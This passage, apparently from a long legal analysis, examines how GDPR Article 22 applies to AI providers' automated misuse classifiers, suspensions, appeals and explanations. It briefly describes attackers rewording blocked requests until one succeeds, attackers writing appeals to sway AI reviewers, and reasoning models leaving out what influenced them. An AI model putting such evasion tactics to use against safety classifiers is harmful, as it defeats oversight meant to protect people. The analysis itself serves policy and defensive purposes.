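The need for speed also varies. If someone asks for a nerve agent recipe, the provider can't wait for an employee to review the request, but its software can prevent the harm by blocking the reply, which is Case A and almost certainly outside Article 22. Once the software blocks dangerous replies, suspending the whole account is less urgent. The best argument for suspending it anyway is that this stops an attacker from rewording the request until something gets through.

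A provider could address that risk by automatically blocking the user from only the dangerous subject, or by suspending the account for a few hours while an employee reads the conversations. Five days were too long in Mekić's case, so a provider that wants to call its suspension an interim measure should have reviewers working on weekends.

Case E has no such urgency, because nobody is in danger while a security researcher waits two days for an answer about a capability they have never had. The provider can avoid automated refusals altogether by letting software approve the easy applications and giving the doubtful ones to an employee.

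### Can an AI system help the reviewer?

Article 22 does not prevent a reviewer from using software, and a reviewer with six months of conversations to read will need some. A language model could translate messages, find relevant passages or show how the user's questions developed. The user is entitled to a person's judgement, which the reviewer can still provide while using these tools.

If the assistant recommends an outcome and the reviewer nearly always accepts it, the recommendation becomes decisive in place of the classifier's score, and the user could make the SCHUFA argument about the assistant instead. A summary can have the same effect, but less visibly. If the assistant leaves out the message in which the user explains that they work in a poisons unit, the reviewer won't know to consider it. An assistant trained on data similar to the classifier's may also repeat the classifier's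 mistakes.

If software rejects an appeal on its own, the user has had no human intervention, but a user whose account it restores has little reason to complain that no person was involved. A provider could therefore let an AI system grant appeals but involve an employee in every refusal. This would shorten the queue without weakening the safeguard, although attackers would soon start writing appeals to persuade the software. The Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, which could limit this approach where that law applies.

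### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The law assumes that a qualified person who looks at an automated result will notice when it is wrong. Experiments give reasons to doubt this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

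| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced ones gave the correct assessment less than half the time. They had authority, competence and the full image, which are roughly the conditions WP251 sets for a reviewer. Expertise helped a good deal, which is a reason to send chemistry flags to chemists, but it did not eliminate the errors.

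The point at which a reviewer sees the score also matters. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Some saw a supposed AI system's advice before giving their own judgement, and others saw it afterwards. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. This supports the way Chloe works, which providers could adopt by hiding the score until the reviewer has entered a provisional view.

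*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

That last finding is encouraging for misuse flags, because an employee who reads a whole conversation can often see what a classifier missed, such as that the "bomb" was in a video game. The evidence is less reassuring for a borderline virology question, where the classifier may be more accurate than the employee. None of these studies involved content moderators at an AI company. Most suggestions in the mammography experiment were right, so the radiologists had reason to trust them. If most flags are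 wrong, as in the earlier example of the provider with 10 million users, moderators might instead learn to distrust them and begin clearing dangerous accounts out of habit.

Overall accuracy would hide that failure. In that example, a reviewer who cleared every flagged account without reading anything would be right 91% of the time. A provider can only find out whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping in cases it already knows to be harmless or harmful and counting each kind of mistake separately. The results could also help or seriously hurt the provider in court.

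### What the reviews would cost

In the same example, the classifier flagged 10,949 users, of whom 9,999 had done nothing wrong. If these flags arose in one month and an employee spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take about 2,737 hours. The provider would need about 17 full-time reviewers, each working 160 hours a month.

The provider could save most of that work by reviewing only appeals. In the first half of 2026, people appealed about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans. At that rate, the hypothetical provider would receive 383 appeals, which one part-time employee could handle. The table compares the options, including one in which the provider first runs the second automated check from the earlier example. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that every appeal comes from an innocent user, which is the most favorable assumption for the appeals system.

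| What employees read | Cases | Hours | Full-time reviewers | Innocent users still restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag, before any restriction | 10,949 | 2,737 | 17 | 0 |
| Flags that pass a second automated check, before any restriction | 1,355 | 339 | 2 | 0 |
| Appeals only, if 3.5% of users appeal | 383 | 96 | 0.6 | 9,616 |
| Appeals only, if 20% of users appeal | 2,190 | 547 | 3.4 | 7,809 |

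Even a perfect appeals team would leave thousands of innocent people restricted, because it never sees most of the mistakes. Making appeals easier helps, but even with a 20% appeal rate the provider would correct fewer than a quarter of its errors. Reviewing only appeals also leaves the restrictions automated, so the provider needs a legal exception for every one that has a significant effect. Genuine human review of every flag before a restriction is imposed could take the restrictions outside Article 22.

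Reviewers make mistakes. If they read all 10,949 flags but cleared only half of the wrong ones, about 5,000 innocent users would still be restricted. Adding the second automated check would cut that to about 250 with the same reviewers. Improving the software therefore helps more than adding reviewers, though the second check also lets more misusers through.

Seventeen reviewers is not a large team for a company with 10 million users, but more flags would require more reviewers. Anthropic would have needed nearly 3,000 full-time reviewers to spend 15 minutes on each of its bans in the first half of 2026, though obvious spam accounts would take much less time. It would have needed about 100 to spend 15 minutes on each appeal.

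A very large provider will probably have to choose which restrictions a person reviews in advance. The ICO's content moderation guidance describes a video service that identifies which of its automated decisions significantly affect users, and an AI provider could sort its flags in a similar way. An employee would review permanent bans on paying or long-established accounts before they took effect. A day-old free account that had sent 4,000 identical messages could be restricted automatically and reviewed only if the user appealed, which they probably wouldn't.

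## The exceptions: contract, legal authorisation and consent

If a provider restricts users automatically and its employees only hear appeals, every restriction with a legal or similarly significant effect must fall under one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the user has explicitly consented. Article 22 has no general exception for safety. A blocked reply (Case A) and a brief, labelled switch to a weaker model (the mild form of Case B) almost certainly don't need an exception, but the other cases might.

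### When is a restriction necessary for a contract?

The contract exception is the obvious one for providers to try, since nearly every user has accepted their terms. But the decision must be "necessary" for the contract, and the CJEU read that word strictly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* in July 2023. The case concerned Article 6 of the GDPR, under which a contract can also justify processing. Meta had combined people's Facebook activity with data from other websites and apps, and argued that this was necessary to deliver the personalised service it had promised.

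The court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral to what the contract promises the user. The company must show that it could not achieve the main object of the contract without the processing. Processing is not necessary merely because it is useful or mentioned in the terms, and the company's argument fails if a workable, less intrusive alternative exists. A court would probably read Article 22 the same way, since it would be odd to apply a looser test to decisions that affect people more.

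A subscriber buys a model's answers, which the model can produce without a misuse classifier. Screening mainly protects other people. The EDPB took a similar view of fraud prevention in its 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services. It said that monitoring and profiling customers for this purpose probably goes beyond what the contract requires, though it may serve a legitimate interest. A legitimate interest is enough for Article 6 but not for Article 22.

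Providers can fairly reply that they sell a screened service and would not sell an unscreened one. Anthropic's decision to hold back new frontier models until its classifiers improved supports this reply, but it shows only that the company needs some screening. A classifier that blocks dangerous replies may be indispensable even if a system that bans the users who prompted them is not.

It is also odd to call a permanent ban necessary for performing a contract, because the ban ends the contract. The provider could argue that enforcing the terms is part of performing the contract. The EDPB accepts that a normal contractual relationship includes some enforcement, such as reminders about unpaid bills, but those reminders are meant to keep the contract going.

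### Volume, speed and severity

Even if the contract requires a restriction, the provider must explain why software has to impose it without human involvement and why a milder restriction would not be enough. The usual reasons are the number of cases, the speed of the threat and the severity of the harm.

Regulators have accepted high volume as a reason to automate decisions. WP251 recognises that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical, and gives the example of an employer with tens of thousands of job applications. The Austrian authority accepted this argument from an energy supplier with 6,000 applications a month. Anthropic issues 63,000 bans a day, roughly 300 times that rate.

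However, a provider has some control over how many cases need human review. In the earlier example of a company with 10 million users, two employees could review every account still flagged after a second automated check, so the company could hardly claim that human review was impossible. It would have a much better argument for accounts that send thousands of identical spam messages, so it should count each kind of restriction separately instead of citing a single total.

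**Speed** matters most against someone who keeps rewording a dangerous request. If a classifier blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If the software suspends the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 14%, because one of the first three attempts must succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can open another account, so the benefit may be smaller. Still, this is a good argument for interrupting access automatically. It doesn't justify a permanent ban, since a suspension of a few hours would stop the attempts just as well while an employee read them.

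The argument from speed is stronger for severe subjects, but a provider can't use the danger of nerve agents to justify automatic bans for spam. In Case C, none of the flags was serious and the software took two months to add them up, so it is hard to see why the account could not stay open for another two days.

| Restriction | Best reason to automate it | Less intrusive option | Does the contract exception apply? |
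|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks on a weaker model without notice (Case B) | Limits what a suspected misuser can obtain | Divert only the risky subject, and say so | Unlikely, because the contract does not require secrecy |
| Suspension after repeated attempts to get weapons instructions | The next attempt may succeed | Suspend for hours, then have an employee decide | Arguable for the first hours |
| Permanent suspension for minor flags (Case C) | The number of flagged accounts | Review before suspending | Unlikely |
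| Closing a pupil's account after a provider's flag (Case D) | The developer can't staff a review team | Read the flagged conversation | Possible for the developer, doubtful for the provider |
| Refusing a researcher's application (Case E) | The number of applications | Let software approve and employees refuse | Depends on the number |

In Case D the provider has no contract with the pupil, but it could argue that the pupil's contract with the tutoring company is enough. The exception in Article 22 covers a contract between the data subject and "a" data controller, which need not mean the controller that makes the decision. The Austrian authority did not let the credit agency KSV1870 rely on the energy supplier's contract in this way. If it had, any company could justify scoring people by finding a customer that had a contract with those people.

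Case E, like the Austrian energy case, concerns entering into a contract. If 200 people a week applied for the restricted capability and an employee spent 15 minutes on each application, the work would take 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. A court would probably expect an AI company to pay for that.

### Does the AI Act authorise automatic restrictions?

The legal authorisation exception looks more promising at first, because the EU's AI Act requires some providers to reduce the risk of misuse. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from how people use their models. They must also test their models, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

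The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. The example mitigations in its safety chapter include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which is what a misuse classifier does, and limiting early access to vetted users, which is close to Case E. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the code. A provider could therefore argue that the system the user is complaining about is exactly what EU law calls for.

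That argument has several problems. Recital 71 of the GDPR refers to decisions that a law *expressly* authorises, whereas Article 55 sets a goal, leaves the method to the provider and does not mention suspending or refusing users. A provider can meet the goal by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, or having employees review flagged accounts. The code names more methods, but signing it is voluntary, so it is hard to describe as a law that authorises something. Neither text states that software may restrict a person without human involvement.

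Safeguards are a bigger obstacle. In SCHUFA, the CJEU required an authorising law to contain measures that protect the person. These include appropriate statistical methods, steps to minimise and correct errors, protection against discrimination, and the three rights in Article 22(3). Neither Article 55 nor the code gives a banned user those rights. A provider can't meet the requirement by granting them itself, because Article 22(2)(b) requires the law to lay them down.

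The AI Act also leaves the GDPR intact. Its recital 10 states that people keep their rights concerning solely automated decisions. Recital 63, on high-risk systems, adds that the Act does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says so.

Even on a generous reading, Article 55 would cover only part of what providers enforce. It might authorise a restriction meant to stop someone building a biological weapon, but not bans for spam, unpaid bills or signing up from an unsupported country. Smaller providers, whose models do not pose systemic risk, could not rely on it.

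Other laws do not provide the missing authorisation. Recital 71 gives fraud prevention as an example of what a law may authorise, and EU payment rules require payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud. But an AI provider that sells subscriptions is not usually a payment firm. The Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires online platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and it gives those users a complaints procedure. However, those rules don't cover most conversations with a model.

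Irish data protection law is relevant because Anthropic's controller for European users is Irish. The Data Protection Act 2018 permits automated decisions that an enactment authorises or requires, if the controller lets people make representations, request human intervention and appeal. These conditions provide much of the protection that SCHUFA requires, but providers still need an enactment that authorises automated bans.

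The legal authorisation exception covers only decisions authorised by EU or member state law, so an order from outside the EU would not qualify. If Anthropic had used software to refuse individual Europeans under the American export controls of June 2026, the controls could have been the reason for those refusals, but they would not have authorised them under Article 22.

A legislature could fix this fairly easily by permitting automatic suspension for specified dangers, limiting it to a day or two, and requiring notice and human review before any extension. National lawmakers would have less freedom than the EU's, because the CJEU held in SCHUFA that they cannot waive the GDPR's basic principles or decide in advance whether a company's interests outweigh a person's rights in every case.

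### Can a user freely consent to automatic bans?

A provider might put a box on its sign-up page that reads "I agree that software may suspend my account." Ticking it could count as explicit consent, provided that the statement is separate from the general terms and explains what may happen. The requirement that consent be freely given is harder to meet. Under a recital to the GDPR, consent is not freely given if the person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under Article 7(4), consent is suspect when a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need.

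*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* is again the closest authority. The CJEU held that users must be able to refuse particular processing without giving up the service entirely, so Meta had to offer them an equivalent alternative, for an appropriate fee if necessary. A company's market dominance does not automatically invalidate consent, but it weighs against finding the consent valid. If users cannot open an account without ticking the AI provider's consent box, their consent is probably invalid.

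Under Article 22, the user only has to be free to refuse a decision made without human involvement, so the alternative could be the same screening with an employee making the final decision. Article 22 does not require an alternative without safety screening, which the provider can't offer because misusers would be the first to choose it.

In the example with 10 million users, suppose that 10% of innocent users and every misuser chose human review. Employees would receive about 1,950 flagged accounts a month, which at 15 minutes each would take 488 hours, or the work of three people. The system would cost little, and the other users' consent might be valid. But the worst misusers could choose human review, while innocent people who had clicked through the sign-up page could lose their accounts to software. The provider could also get most of the benefit by having employees review severe restrictions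 for everyone.

Consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give, which makes it a poor basis for enforcement. A user who received a warning on Monday could withdraw consent on Tuesday. After that, the provider could still suspend the account, but a person would have to make the decision.

Consent suits Case E better. The application page could offer the researcher an answer from software within a minute or from an employee within two days. This would be a real choice as long as the employee did not simply repeat the software's decision. Because the researcher would be asking for a particular decision at a particular moment, the provider could explain what it involved much more clearly than it could explain a possible ban to a new subscriber.

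### Health, politics and religion in prompts

Even when an exception applies, Article 22(4) restricts decisions based on sensitive data. A contract is not enough for these, so the provider needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

This restriction could apply to much of a user's chat history. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the strict rules cover the whole set if even one item is sensitive, whether or not the company wanted that item. Two months of conversations will often include a diagnosis or a remark about religion, so a provider that uses them all to calculate an account score may be handling sensitive data for most of its users.

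The provider's best answer is that paragraph 4 applies only to decisions *based on* sensitive data. A chemistry classifier may read a message in which the user mentions having diabetes, but the mention need not affect the score. The provider could test this by deleting such passages from a sample of flagged conversations and scoring them again. If the results barely changed, it would have some evidence that its decisions were not based on the sensitive data. If removing references to Islam made an extremism score fall sharply, the provider would have a problem under paragraph 4 and probably a discrimination problem too.

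That answer doesn't work when the classifier is meant to detect something sensitive, such as self-harm or extremist views. Showing someone a helpline number is unlikely to affect them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, although the GDPR's general rules on sensitive data still do. If the software locked the account or alerted the police on its own, Article 22(4) would matter. The AI Act permits some use of sensitive data to find and correct bias, which shows that the EU can write such a permission when it wants to, but the Act has no equivalent for detecting misuse.

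Article 10 of the GDPR also restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, and lawyers disagree about whether this includes mere suspicion. A provider that labels someone as a suspected fraudster or weapons builder should get advice on Article 10.

### What changes if the user is a child?

Article 22 does not mention children, so WP251 does not treat recital 71's statement about them as an absolute ban. It advises companies generally not to rely on the three exceptions for decisions about children, but accepts that some automated decisions may be necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

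That allowance arguably covers age prediction when it only filters harmful content. It would cover closing the pupil's account in Case D only if the closure protects the pupil, and not if the aim is to keep the tutoring company on good terms with its AI provider.

The exceptions are also harder to rely on for children. National law often lets minors get out of contracts, which makes a contract an unreliable basis for automated decisions about them. For online services that rely on consent, Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though countries may lower that age to as little as 13. A provider may not know which users are children until it has used software to estimate their ages. The safest course is to have an employee review any serious restriction on an account that the provider knows or suspects belongs to a minor.

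### How the Digital Omnibus could change Article 22

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing the article's right and its exceptions with a conditional permission. A controller could make a solely automated decision only if the contract, legal authorisation or consent condition was met. The contract condition would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

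AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, joins EDRi in describing the present rule as a prohibition that the Commission would loosen. The words "only if" would still rule out every other automated decision, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission less strictly.

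The new wording of the contract condition would help providers more. A company would no longer have to show that human review was impractical, so the cost of 17 reviewers, or 3,000, would no longer affect that part of the test. It would still have to show that the contract required the restriction. A permanent ban for minor flags could fail the test for that reason alone under the strict reading in the Meta case.

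The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026. In April the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, reported that it had considered the opinion further when redrafting.

By then the member states had begun to move away from the Commission's proposed structure. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text appeared to remove the structural changes to Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft of recital 38, which explains the reform of Article 22, restated the right not to be subject to automated processing.

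The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, shows how the two ideas could fit together. Its recital 38 begins with the existing right, but also states that a controller may use software under the contract exception even if a human could make the decision. It adds that where several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the less intrusive one. Users could then no longer object that an employee might have decided, but they could still argue that a short suspension would have worked as well as a ban.

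Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that the presidency withdrew the June draft from a meeting of ambassadors because too few governments supported it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. The adopted text, to which White links, is Council document ST 14756/26. Anyone advising a provider should take the wording of Article 22 and recital 38 from that document, because negotiations continued for four months after the June draft.

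According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, a new article in the October position would also confirm that companies may rely on a legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system. This could settle the Article 6 ground for running a misuse classifier, but a provider would still need an Article 22 exception before letting the classifier ban people. Cornelißen adds that companies would have to apply safeguards and respect people's right to object, whatever their legal ground.

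There would also be a narrow exception for sensitive data that end up in training material incidentally, but not for sensitive data that a company collects on purpose. The June draft explicitly excluded sensitive data that people give to an AI system once it is in use. If the final law keeps that exclusion, the exception will not cover sensitive data in users' prompts.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had no position yet on 25 October. Parliament expects to settle one in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. They may be difficult. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described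 the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October, and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy.

The current Article 22 therefore still applies, and the CJEU reads it as a prohibition. A provider that suspends a user today must justify the suspension under that text. A more permissive law in 2027 or later would not normally make an earlier unlawful decision lawful.

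## What explanation a restricted user is owed

When a provider restricts someone automatically, that person can demand to know how the software reached the result. This right applies whether or not an exception permits the restriction, since an unlawful decision is still an Article 22 decision. The leading authority is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

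### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret.

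CK had received only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at its prediction about her. The ruling became final, but when CK tried to enforce it, the City Council of Vienna refused because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

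CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the score the agency explained showed very good credit and so could not have led to the refusal. The profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

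### What the judges required

The Court of Justice held that a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when software used their data to reach a result. The judges took this wording partly from other language versions of the GDPR. The English text of Article 15(1)(h) uses "logic", while the Czech text uses a word for procedure and the Polish text uses a word for principles. The word corresponding to "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch text and "relevant" in the Romanian text, and the judges treated these senses as complementary.

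Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because only recital 71 mentions one. The judges found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), and held that it covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Their main argument was that people need to understand the reasons for a decision to properly use their Article 22(3) rights to express their view and contest it.

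They also gave some guidance on what an explanation should look like:

- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the software used.
- Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.
- For profiling such as CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

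Under this guidance, a suspended user probably can't insist on a copy of the classifier, and a provider can't meet its duty to explain by sending a 40-page technical paper. The judges neither adopted nor rejected the Vienna expert's list. The formula alone would have failed their test, but the value CK received for each factor would probably help someone contest a score.

The agency had to explain how it had obtained the actual result and why that differed from the score it had sent her. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets from the person must show them to a regulator or court.

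### Notice, explanation and access to the data

The GDPR gives the user in Case C three kinds of information, and a provider can comply with one duty while breaching another.

| | When the provider must give it | What the user in Case C should get | Limited to Article 22 decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** (Articles 13 and 14) | Unprompted, when it collects the data, or normally within a month if the data come from elsewhere | A general statement that software suspends accounts, how it does so and what follows | Yes |
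| **Explanation** (Article 15(1)(h)) | On request | An account of how the software reached this suspension | Yes |
| **Access** (Article 15(1) and (3)) | On request | A copy of the conversations, flags and scores | No |

CK's complaint was partly about missing data. The judges held that if the agency had failed to give her the profile behind the refusal, she should obtain it through the right of access. They added that data that a controller generates itself fall under Article 14. A misuse score is data of this kind, so a provider should tell users that it keeps such scores and include them when a user asks for a copy of their data. The Amsterdam court similarly ordered X to give Danny Mekić his reputation scores and labels.

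A suspended user should ask for both the data and the explanation. A line reading "chem_weapons 0.83" is personal data, but it means little to the user without an explanation. The user also can't check an explanation without the underlying flags, as CK found.

The right of access is also the user's best way to respond when a provider denies that Article 22 applies. In 2023 the CJEU held in *Pankki S*, a Finnish banking case, that people can find out when and why someone consulted their data, though not usually which employee did so. If the suspension came one second after the last flag and nobody opened the file in between, the user has good evidence that no employee took the decision.

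Anthropic offers banned users a data export, but warns that it may limit what they can access, depending on the violation. If the export omitted the flagged conversations, it would leave out what the user needed for an appeal. The user could still make a formal access request, and Anthropic would need a ground in the GDPR, such as the rights of other people, to refuse any part of it.

### What three providers tell European users

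Anthropic's policy of June 2024 already stated that the company makes no solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and ConductAtlas shows the same sentence in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. The sentence's examples of similarly significant effects are those on a person's "financial circumstances or ability to access essential goods or services".

These examples suggest that the company may be relying partly on the view that a Claude account is not essential. They leave out employment and education, which EU regulators include in WP251. They also don't address the separate argument that ending a paid subscription is a legal effect.

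OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, contains no statement about automated decisions, and its list of users' statutory rights omits Article 22. OpenAI does disclose that it estimates users' ages and monitors content to prevent misuse. For both, it relies on legal obligations or, where it has none, mainly on legitimate interests. Neither basis is in itself an exception under Article 22.

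OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers and reasoning models among the company's detection tools. It says that employees "may review flagged content" and that OpenAI "may notify you with details and reasons" after taking action. Under this wording, OpenAI could restrict a user without any employee reviewing the case. If any such restriction is an Article 22 decision, OpenAI must give reasons when the user asks for them.

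Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) contains no statement on automated decisions either. Google relies on legitimate interests to detect abuse, including when it updates its safety classifiers, and has human reviewers read some chats to address violations of its terms. The notice supplements Google's general privacy policy, so a user would have to read both.

Articles 13 and 14 require a statement only from a company that makes Article 22 decisions, so a provider that makes none can lawfully stay silent. Anthropic, which denies making such decisions, and the other companies, which say nothing, therefore take much the same legal position, although the denial is easier to test. If a regulator found that a provider's software did make such decisions, the provider would have failed to inform every user subject to that software, including those it never banned.

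None of these notices lists a misuse score or behavioural flag among the kinds of data the company holds. Someone who read all of them would learn that software looks for misuse, but not that flags might build up against their account.

### Can anyone explain a neural classifier?

The Vienna expert could ask for a formula because a traditional credit score is often a weighted sum of factors. A neural classifier calculates its score from a very large number of internal values, which developers set through training rather than choosing one by one. Developers can describe what they trained the classifier to detect and how often it makes mistakes, but they often can't say why one sentence scored 0.91 and a similar one 0.40.

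Explaining the "procedure and principles" demands less of providers than giving a complete causal account. Much of the procedure in Case C is ordinary software that counts flags, which the provider can explain exactly. For the classifier, the provider can state which text it reads, which rules its training examples illustrated, and what happens when a score is high enough.

A truthful explanation of the policy, the inputs, the threshold rule and the consequence is probably enough, provided that it is specific to the user. "Our classifier looks for prohibited content, and we suspend accounts with too many flags" may be accurate, but suspended users couldn't tell from it which of their data had counted. If the provider identifies the flagged conversations and the rule they supposedly broke, the user can reread them and respond without understanding the network, for example by pointing out that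 a mention of poison was part of a detective story.

The same approach works badly when the score depends on signals the user can't inspect. Suppose a neural model rates accounts by their age, hours of activity and resemblance to accounts the provider has already banned. Telling a user that "usage patterns" produced a high rating gives them nothing to dispute.

The judges' suggestion about different data is more useful here, because the provider can follow it without knowing how the network works internally. It can change one input at a time, run the model again and report what would have altered the outcome, for example that an account three months older would have stayed open. But the provider chooses which changes to report, and could mislead the user by reporting a trivial one and omitting the signal that mattered most.

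Both kinds of explanation require good records. Anthropic retrained its cyber classifier in June 2026 and its biology classifier in August, so flags gathered over a few months can come from different versions. Running the current classifier on an old conversation doesn't show what the provider applied at the time. To explain a suspension in Case C, the provider needs to have kept each score, the version that produced it and the threshold in force that day. A provider that has discarded these records can hardly cite the complexity of neural networks as its reason for failing to explain the suspension.

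### Reasons written afterwards by a language model

A provider that suspends tens of thousands of accounts a day might want to automate the explanations too. It could give a language model the flagged conversation and the usage rules, then ask why the account was suspended. The answer would be fluent and specific to the user, but it would be a guess, because the model would have no record of what happened inside the classifier.

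Suppose a user's dog has eaten a castor bean, and the user asks how much ricin one bean contains. The classifier flags the question because of its technical vocabulary. When asked for a reason, the language model writes that the user "sought information about the potency of a biological toxin for possible misuse". The user then spends the appeal denying an intention that the classifier never measured, instead of pointing out that it misclassified a worried pet owner's question.

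No court appears to have ruled on explanations of this kind, but the word "actually" in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment is a strong argument against them. The "equal weighting" explanation in that case was also plausible, but it did not fit the decision that CK wanted explained.

A provider can legitimately use a language model to put its records into plain language or translate them, as long as every fact in the text comes from those records. It can also have the model reassess the conversation, if it presents the result as a new assessment and still explains the original decision.

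The hardest case is when a reasoning model made the original decision and wrote out its reasoning first. That text was part of the procedure, so it is much better evidence than a reason invented later. But such models can leave out things that influenced their answers, so a provider should not present the text as a complete account of the decision.

A provider can test whether its explanations are true by taking, say, 200 of them, deleting the passage each one cites as the reason for the flag, and scoring the conversations again. If 180 fell below the threshold, the flag would usually have depended on the cited passage. If only 40 did, the provider should stop sending the explanations until it had found out why. A score that stays above the threshold doesn't always mean the explanation was false, because a conversation can contain two passages that would each have triggered the flag on their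 own.

### Two notices for Case C

The first notice below does not adequately answer a request for an explanation. Its wording is invented, but its style is typical of the notices people receive when they lose an online account.

| What the provider writes | What it does for the user |
|---|---|
| "We have suspended your account because your activity violated our Usage Policy." | Tells them the consequence, but not which rule they broke or when |
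| "We use advanced technology that considers many factors to keep everyone safe." | Hints that software was involved, without identifying any of their data |
| "For security reasons, we cannot share further details." | Refuses all further information, which even a valid trade secret would not normally justify |
| "You may appeal using this form." | Gives them a way to reply, but nothing to reply to |

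The second notice is probably adequate. It assumes that the provider suspends an account once it has collected eight flags within 60 days.

| What the provider writes | What it does for the user |
|---|---|
| "Our software suspended your account at 14:06 on 30 October. No employee reviewed the decision first." | Tells them that the decision was automated, so they can invoke Article 22 |
| "A classifier scores your conversations for content that our rules prohibit. A high score adds a flag, and eight flags within 60 days lead to suspension." | Describes the procedure, and shows that no single message caused the suspension |
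| "You received eight flags from 3 September to 30 October, all under our rule on dangerous chemicals. We list the conversations below and mark the passages." | Identifies the data used, so that they can supply context or report that someone else used the account |
| "We trained the classifier on examples of people seeking help to poison someone. It sometimes flags fiction and toxicology by mistake. We cannot say exactly why it scored each passage as it did." | Explains the principle, admits the limits of the explanation and suggests what kind of mistake to look for |
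| "With seven flags, your account would have stayed open." | Shows that one successful objection would have changed the result |
| "You cannot send messages, but you can download your files. We have paused your subscription payments." | Sets out the consequences, so that they can make other arrangements for their work |
| "Reply here to dispute any flag. An employee who can restore your account will read your reply and the conversations within two days." | Lets them contest the decision before a person |
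| "You can also ask for a copy of your flags and scores." | Lets them check the explanation against the data |

The second notice still takes only a minute or two to read. Its one gap is that it doesn't explain why the classifier reacted to a particular passage, and a court might want more about that if the marked passages looked entirely harmless. The provider might also object that misusers would learn from a published limit to stop at seven flags. This secrecy argument would not justify withholding the rest of the notice.

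Almost everything in the explanation comes from records that the provider needs anyway, so software could fill it in without an employee or a language model inventing anything. A large number of suspensions is therefore a poor reason for giving vague explanations. If the user may be a child, Article 12(1) calls for particular care to use clear and plain language, so the explanation would have to avoid the word "classifier".

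The provider owes the individual explanation only when the user asks for it. Sending it with the suspension would still make sense, because the user could write a relevant appeal on the first day instead of waiting up to a month for a reply.

### Fines for unexplained decisions

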